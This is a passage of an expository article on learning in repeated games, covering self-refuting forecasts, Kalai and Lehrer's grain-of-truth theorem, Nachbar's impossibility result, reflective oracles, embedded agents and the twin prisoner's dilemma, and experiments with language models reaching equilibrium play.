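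Let $q$ be the published probability that the mismatcher shows heads, and $R(q)$ the actual probability once both players have read the forecast. Then $R(q) = 0$ if $q$ is above 1/2, and $R(q) = 1$ if it is below. At 1/2 the players are indifferent, so $R(q)$ can take any value from 0 to 1. A forecast that stays true after publication must be a fixed point, meaning that $q = R(q)$, which is possible only at 1/2.

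This problem arises for a world model whenever the agents it describes also use it. If a navigation app predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers take another route and the jam may never form. An accurate model therefore has to account for the effect of its own forecasts.

Two players who model each other could each try to predict the other by running a copy of the other's program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that the first program would then simulate the second, which would simulate the first, and neither would ever finish. The learning rules that circle the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors avoid this regress only because they react to payoffs and do not model the opponent.

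### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can learn to predict each other without simulating each other. Their players repeat a game forever, see every action, and value later rewards less than earlier ones. Each knows their own payoffs but not the other players'. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each player starts with beliefs about the strategy that each opponent is using, and updates them by Bayes' rule.
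- Each player plays a best response to those beliefs, taking all future rounds into account.
- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The simplest way to meet this condition is to give positive probability to the strategies that the others in fact use. The theorem needs slightly less: anything that has positive probability under the actual strategies must also have positive probability under the player's beliefs.

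An opponent who is also learning can still follow a single fixed strategy, because a strategy here is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of the game. As Kang explains, an opponent with a fixed prior and a fixed way of updating and choosing follows one such rule throughout, even if their moves change constantly.

Kalai and Lehrer conclude that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, from some round on, play stays within $\varepsilon$ of the play of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy. The proof has three steps.

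1. Predictions become accurate. If a player gives the true strategies a prior weight $w$, the probability that the player assigns to any history is at least $w$ times its true probability. The player's expected prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and added up over all rounds, is therefore at most $-\log w$. With $w = 1/1000$ the total is at most 6.9, however long the game lasts. Infinitely many rounds share this finite total, so the errors shrink towards zero.
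2. Each player is now playing a best response to a nearly correct forecast of what will happen. Their beliefs about what would happen after moves that nobody makes can still be wrong, because nothing ever tests them. Kalai and Lehrer call this situation a subjective equilibrium.
3. The same play could have come from a Nash equilibrium. Leave everyone's behaviour unchanged as long as play goes as expected, but if one player deviates, let the others respond as that player believed they would. Each player's policy is then a best response to the others' adjusted strategies.

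The last step relies on everyone seeing the actions and knowing their own payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues note that without both conditions, a player can get stuck. For example, someone who wrongly believes that any change of routine would be disastrous never tries one, and so never discovers the mistake.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a simple example of beliefs with a grain of truth. Suppose both players earn 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other player earns nothing. The strategy $g_t$, where $t$ may be infinite, cooperates until round $t$ and then defects, and it also defects forever once either player has defected. If you believe that your opponent uses one of these strategies, your best plan is to cooperate until the risk of betrayal becomes too high, or forever if it never does, and to defect forever once cooperation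 has broken down. That plan is also one of the $g_t$, so this set of strategies contains the best response to any beliefs about which of them your opponent uses.

Richer lists of strategies rarely contain the players' best responses. If player 1's best response is missing from player 2's list, adding it changes player 2's beliefs. This may change player 2's best response, which may then be missing from player 1's list. Finding a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses became known as the grain-of-truth problem.

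### Why prediction and best response can conflict

In 1997 John Nachbar argued that the two requirements on Kalai and Lehrer's players, learning to predict and playing a best response, often conflict. Matching pennies is an example. Suppose the matcher follows a deterministic strategy $\sigma$. The mismatcher could follow a strategy $\sigma'$ that computes $\sigma$'s next move and shows the opposite, and therefore wins every round. But if the matcher learned to predict $\sigma'$, a best response would soon win the matcher nearly every round. So either the matcher never learns to predict $\sigma'$, or $\sigma$ is not a best response to what the matcher has learned.

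In the general form that Wyeth and colleagues give, the result concerns repeated games in which no player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who is predictable pays for it. In these games, no class of strategies can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
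- **Purity:** for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one whose every move has more than some fixed probability under the randomised strategy.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

Purity extends the argument to players who randomise, because an opponent can then be built to contradict the deterministic stand-in.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 from different premises. They assumed that players best respond to their beliefs, and that each payoff includes a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. They showed that for almost every draw of the payoffs, such players neither learn to predict each other nor approach a Nash equilibrium in games like matching pennies.

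Suppose the matcher earns 1.01 points for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. The two sides are equally good only if the matcher believes that the mismatcher will show heads with probability exactly $1/2.01$, or about 49.75%. With any other belief, one side is strictly better, and a player who best responds will show it with certainty. When payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that a belief exactly equals the required number is zero, so both players choose deterministically. If they could also predict each other, each could exploit the other, but they cannot both win.

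Neither result contradicts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which applies only if the players have a grain of truth. Together, the results suggest that players in competitive games will rarely have one.

### Reflective oracles

The solution came from the reflective oracle, a mathematical device that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. Any program can query the oracle by submitting a description of a program, the history so far, an action and a number $p$. The oracle returns whether the described program will choose that action with probability above $p$. The described program may also query the same oracle.

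Such a desk seems impossible, because someone could write a contrary program that submits its own description to find out whether it will show heads with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the desk always replies yes, the program always shows tails, and if the desk always replies no, the program always shows heads, so the desk is wrong either way.

The definition avoids the contradiction by leaving one case open. The desk must be right when the true probability is above or below $p$, but may reply at random when it equals $p$. For the contrary program, the desk tosses a fair coin. The program then shows heads exactly half the time, and since this is the open case, neither reply is wrong. The desk has found the fixed point of the self-refuting forecast. (It also has to deal with programs that run forever without choosing anything. It assigns their missing probability to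 the available actions.)

A player can use the desk to predict an opponent without simulating them, which ends the regress. The player asks the desk whether the probability of heads is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range about 0.001 wide.

The player can then work out the value $V$ of each action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To choose between heads and tails, it enquires about a program that outputs "heads" with probability

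$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails}) + 1\big]$$

This is above 1/2 when heads is better and below 1/2 when tails is better. If heads and tails are equally good, the desk replies at random, with whatever probability makes all of its replies consistent. Players who only look for the best action can therefore end up randomising in the proportions an equilibrium requires.

### A class that contains its own best responses

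Wyeth and colleagues study the class of all strategies that a program with access to one reflective oracle can compute, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. They prove that the class also contains a best response to every set of beliefs that such a program can compute, and a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in the class. A player who uses this mixture as a prior has a grain of truth about any opponent in the class, including one who reasons in the same way. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein published the first solution of this kind in 2016, but it dealt mainly with unknown games and did not fully prove the case that Kalai and Lehrer had posed.

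Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class violates purity. It contains a strategy for two-action games that, in round $t$, asks the oracle what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would probably do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list. In the corresponding round, the contrary strategy gives the deterministic strategy's move zero probability, so no deterministic strategy in the class can stand in for the contrary one.

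Foster and Young's argument fails for another reason. The class is countable, so it excludes payoffs with arbitrary real-valued noise. The oracle can also adjust the probabilities it assigns to unfinished programs, which lets it make two actions exactly equal in value. The limit on payoffs matters little in practice, because any payoff stored in a computer is a computable number, but the oracle is a demanding assumption.

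What converges depends on what the players know:

- If they know the game and repeat it with full view of each other's actions, Bayesian players with this prior approach a Nash equilibrium in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.
- If they do not know the game, and perhaps cannot see each other's actions, Bayesian players may explore too little. Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling instead. A player draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, plays the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response then tends to 1. The players do not even have to know at the start that there are other players.

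Neither result describes early play. Wyeth and colleagues remark that a Bayesian whose opponent has usually chosen rock in similar past games might sensibly choose paper, whatever the equilibrium is. How long such play lasts depends on the prior.

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answers. Nobody can tell how close the current guess is, though. A simpler example is deciding whether a program will ever stop. One can guess "no" and change the guess to "yes" if the program stops. The guess is eventually right, but one may never be certain that a "no" is final.

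The players must also share the same oracle. Many oracles exist, and they may break the same ties differently, so this requirement assumes away a coordination problem that real players would have to solve. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify in general, but tentatively suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### Agents that predict their own actions

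In all of these models, a player predicts the rest of the world and treats its own policy as separate. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that also predict their own policies. They call these agents embedded because each agent's model includes the agent itself. Such an agent has beliefs about possible "universes", each of which specifies how the agent will act and how everything else will respond.

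This allows the agent to learn about others from its own choices. MetaMind assumes that agents who act alike have similar goals. An embedded agent can also be uncertain how similar the others are, and can revise its view as it acts. For a repeated game with two players, its forecast of the other player's action $b$, if it takes action $a$ after history $h$, is

$$P(b \mid h, a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h, a)\; \lambda(b \mid h)$$

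Here $\lambda$ is a universe and $w$ is the agent's belief in it. Within each universe the players choose independently, so $a$ has no effect on $b$. But $a$ changes the forecast because it is evidence about which universe the agent is in. An ordinary Bayesian player would use $w(\lambda \mid h)$.

#### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above against what may be an exact copy of itself. Let $c$ be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and $d$ the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating earns $2c$ on average and defecting earns $3d + (1 - d) = 1 + 2d$, so cooperating is better if $c - d > 1/2$. If the other player is certain to be a copy, $c = 1$ and $d = 0$, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Defecting is better against a stranger whose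 choice is unrelated to the agent's, because then $c = d$.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider copies that do not know they are copies. The two agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and otherwise expects a stranger drawn from a list of deterministic strategies. A copy always makes the same choice as the agent, so $c - d$ equals the agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and the agent cooperates once that probability exceeds 1/2.

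Take $\alpha = 10\%$. Suppose that, as long as both players defect, 5% of the strangers would go on defecting forever, while half of the rest switch to cooperation in each round. At first both agents defect. Every round in which the two choices agree is evidence that they are copies:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 28% |
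| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 50.4% |

Both agents start to cooperate in the fifth round and never stop. If $\alpha$ had been 4%, the probability would never have risen above about 45%, because a stranger who always defects would have been equally likely to produce the same record. Both agents would have defected forever. A small difference in the agents' priors can therefore determine whether they end up cooperating or defecting in the same game.

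Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple explanations favours a high $\alpha$, because the description of two identical agents is about half as long as that of two different ones. Each pair of identical agents is therefore more probable than each comparable pair of different agents. But there are far more pairs of different agents, so this argument alone does not show that $\alpha$ is high enough.

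#### Embedded equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action assumes that the others' policies stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues replace this assumption. They start from a distribution $q$, known to all players, over the ways in which the players' policies may be related. Suppose the players follow certain policies. When player $i$ considers an action $a$ after history $h$, the probability of the next observation $e$ is

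$$p(e \mid h, a) = \begin{cases} \upsilon_i(e \mid h, a) & \text{if } h \text{ followed by } a \text{ can occur under the current policies} \\ q(e \mid h, a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\upsilon_i$ gives the true probabilities from player $i$'s point of view. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is a best response to $p$, and if $q$ allows for the way the policies are in fact related.

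If the players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma are copies under $q$, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Neither player ever defects, so the expected result of defecting depends on $q$, and under $q$ the other player would defect too. If the players are unrelated under $q$, only mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium. A forecaster therefore needs to know $q$ as well as the payoffs.

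Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for embedded agents in repeated games. If the agents have a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability, they approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then plays a best response to its own beliefs, which correctly predict what happens, but two agents may disagree about what an untried action would lead to. Reaching an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents share one $q$, requires further conditions. To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles and also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that can predict programs that use it.

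#### The causal objection

Under causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, a player should defect even when it is certain that the other player is its copy. The two choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other, and defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. On this view, cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate but does not cause it to. Formally, a causal agent updates its beliefs on what it observes, but does not update them on its own action while planning.

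Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. They argue that the causal view wrongly treats the choice as independent of the copy's. The same algorithm produces both choices, so the copies cannot choose differently, and a copy that concludes it should defect gets 1 point instead of 2. Their practical reason is that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities from sequences of actions and observations, and do not easily support the calculation that causal decision theory requires.

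The evidential approach is strongest when the agents are exact copies. When they are not, their actions can be correlated through causes other than shared reasoning, as concessions and agreement are in recorded negotiations. An agent that conceded to make agreement more likely would be relying on a correlation that may not hold for its own decision. The approach therefore needs a model that separates shared reasoning from other causes of correlation, because a conditional probability alone does not separate them.

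### Language models that update and respond

Kang extends Kalai and Lehrer's argument to language models, which do not reliably pick the action with the highest expected reward. The proof covers agents that draw one guess about the opponent's whole strategy and play a best response to it, a procedure Kang also uses in the experiments.

Acting on one guess costs something compared with weighing up all of them. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, Kang shows that the expected loss is at most

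$$1 - \sum_g p(g)^2$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of guess $g$. This is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With two guesses at 80% and 20% it is 0.32, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. As the agent learns, the loss disappears. Kang proves that play then eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, without further training of the models.

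The proof requires a good deal:

- The players see all actions. In the basic version they also know the payoffs, and an extension covers players who learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards.
- Each agent chooses from a finite list of possible opponent strategies, and the true one is on it.
- The evidence eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response.
- The agent carries out the plan it has selected.
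- For at least one player, announcing a move in advance is no worse than being held down by the opponents as far as they can manage.

The condition about announcing a move comes from Thomas Norman's 2022 work, which showed that Nachbar's conflict often disappears if players only have to predict what actually happens, not what would happen after every possible history. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who announces defection earns 1, which is also the lowest payoff an opponent can force on them. In rock-paper-scissors with paper doubled, the best announcement is scissors, which loses 1 point to rock, while a player who keeps the move secret can guarantee an average of 0. Kang's theorem therefore excludes the games in which self-refuting forecasts cause the most trouble.

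In the experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B, Kang ran each of the three procedures 20 times per game. Scores are the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which the players met the criterion, and ranges are across the five games.

| Criterion | Chooses directly | Predicts the next move | Guesses the whole strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium play | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative pattern | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
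| The same pattern, payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The contrast in the second row is striking, but the set-up supplied much of what the theorem assumes. The prompts listed and described the possible strategies, and for the cooperative pattern they also told each player to expect the opponent to follow it. The procedure that guesses whole strategies then found its reply by simulating the candidates. The experiment shows that agents can keep up a cooperative pattern once they expect it and plan ahead, but not that a language model would come up with the right list of strategies by itself. GPT-5.4's poor estimates of its opponent's beliefs in hide-and-seek are a reason to doubt that it would.

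### What applies to a trained, finite model

Giving every possible move some probability, as a neural network usually does, is not enough to provide a grain of truth. Suppose an opponent always plays scissors and a network predicts scissors with 90% probability every round. The network gives 100 rounds of scissors a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and this falls towards zero as the game continues. Its total error grows by about 0.105 every round, whereas with a grain of truth the total would stay below a fixed limit.

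Researchers could use this as a test by letting a model watch long games by programs whose exact probabilities they know, and adding up how much its prediction error exceeds a perfect forecaster's. If the total levels off, the model is behaving as if the program's strategy were on its list. If the total keeps growing steadily, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem gives no reason to expect the model's users to reach equilibrium. A model with a two-second memory, like the live version of MIRA, will generally fail this test against an opponent who reacts to earlier events.

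The ceiling applies directly to a program that keeps an explicit list of opponents. With ten equally probable types, the total error is at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3, if the real opponent is one of them. This bound is no longer guaranteed if a rival who knows the list chooses a strategy that is not on it.

Nachbar's contrary opponent is also practical, because it requires neither an infinite game nor an oracle. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic matching-pennies program can run it, see which side it will show next, and show the opposite. This wins every round and takes about as much computation as running the program. More training does not help, since the opponent can copy the retrained program too. A program that chooses each side with probability one half, using random numbers that the opponent cannot see, breaks even on average against any opponent.

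Nobody can train a reflective oracle, but for a small game a solver can find a forecast that remains correct after the players respond to it, such as a Nash or quantal response equilibrium. Players with different solvers may still settle on different equilibria. In practice, copies of one model with the same solver come closest to Wyeth and colleagues' shared oracle.

The theory of embedded agents is the closest to existing designs, because some transformers already predict actions and observations in a single sequence. If the training games are between copies of one deterministic policy in a symmetric game, such a model will learn that both players always choose the same action. A planner that relies on this will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which earns 2 points against a copy but 0 against an unfamiliar player who defects. If the training data also included games between different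 policies, the model would learn when the correlation holds. With a joint-action model, the correlation can enter only through the separate model that predicts the other player's choice, so a developer can check for it there.
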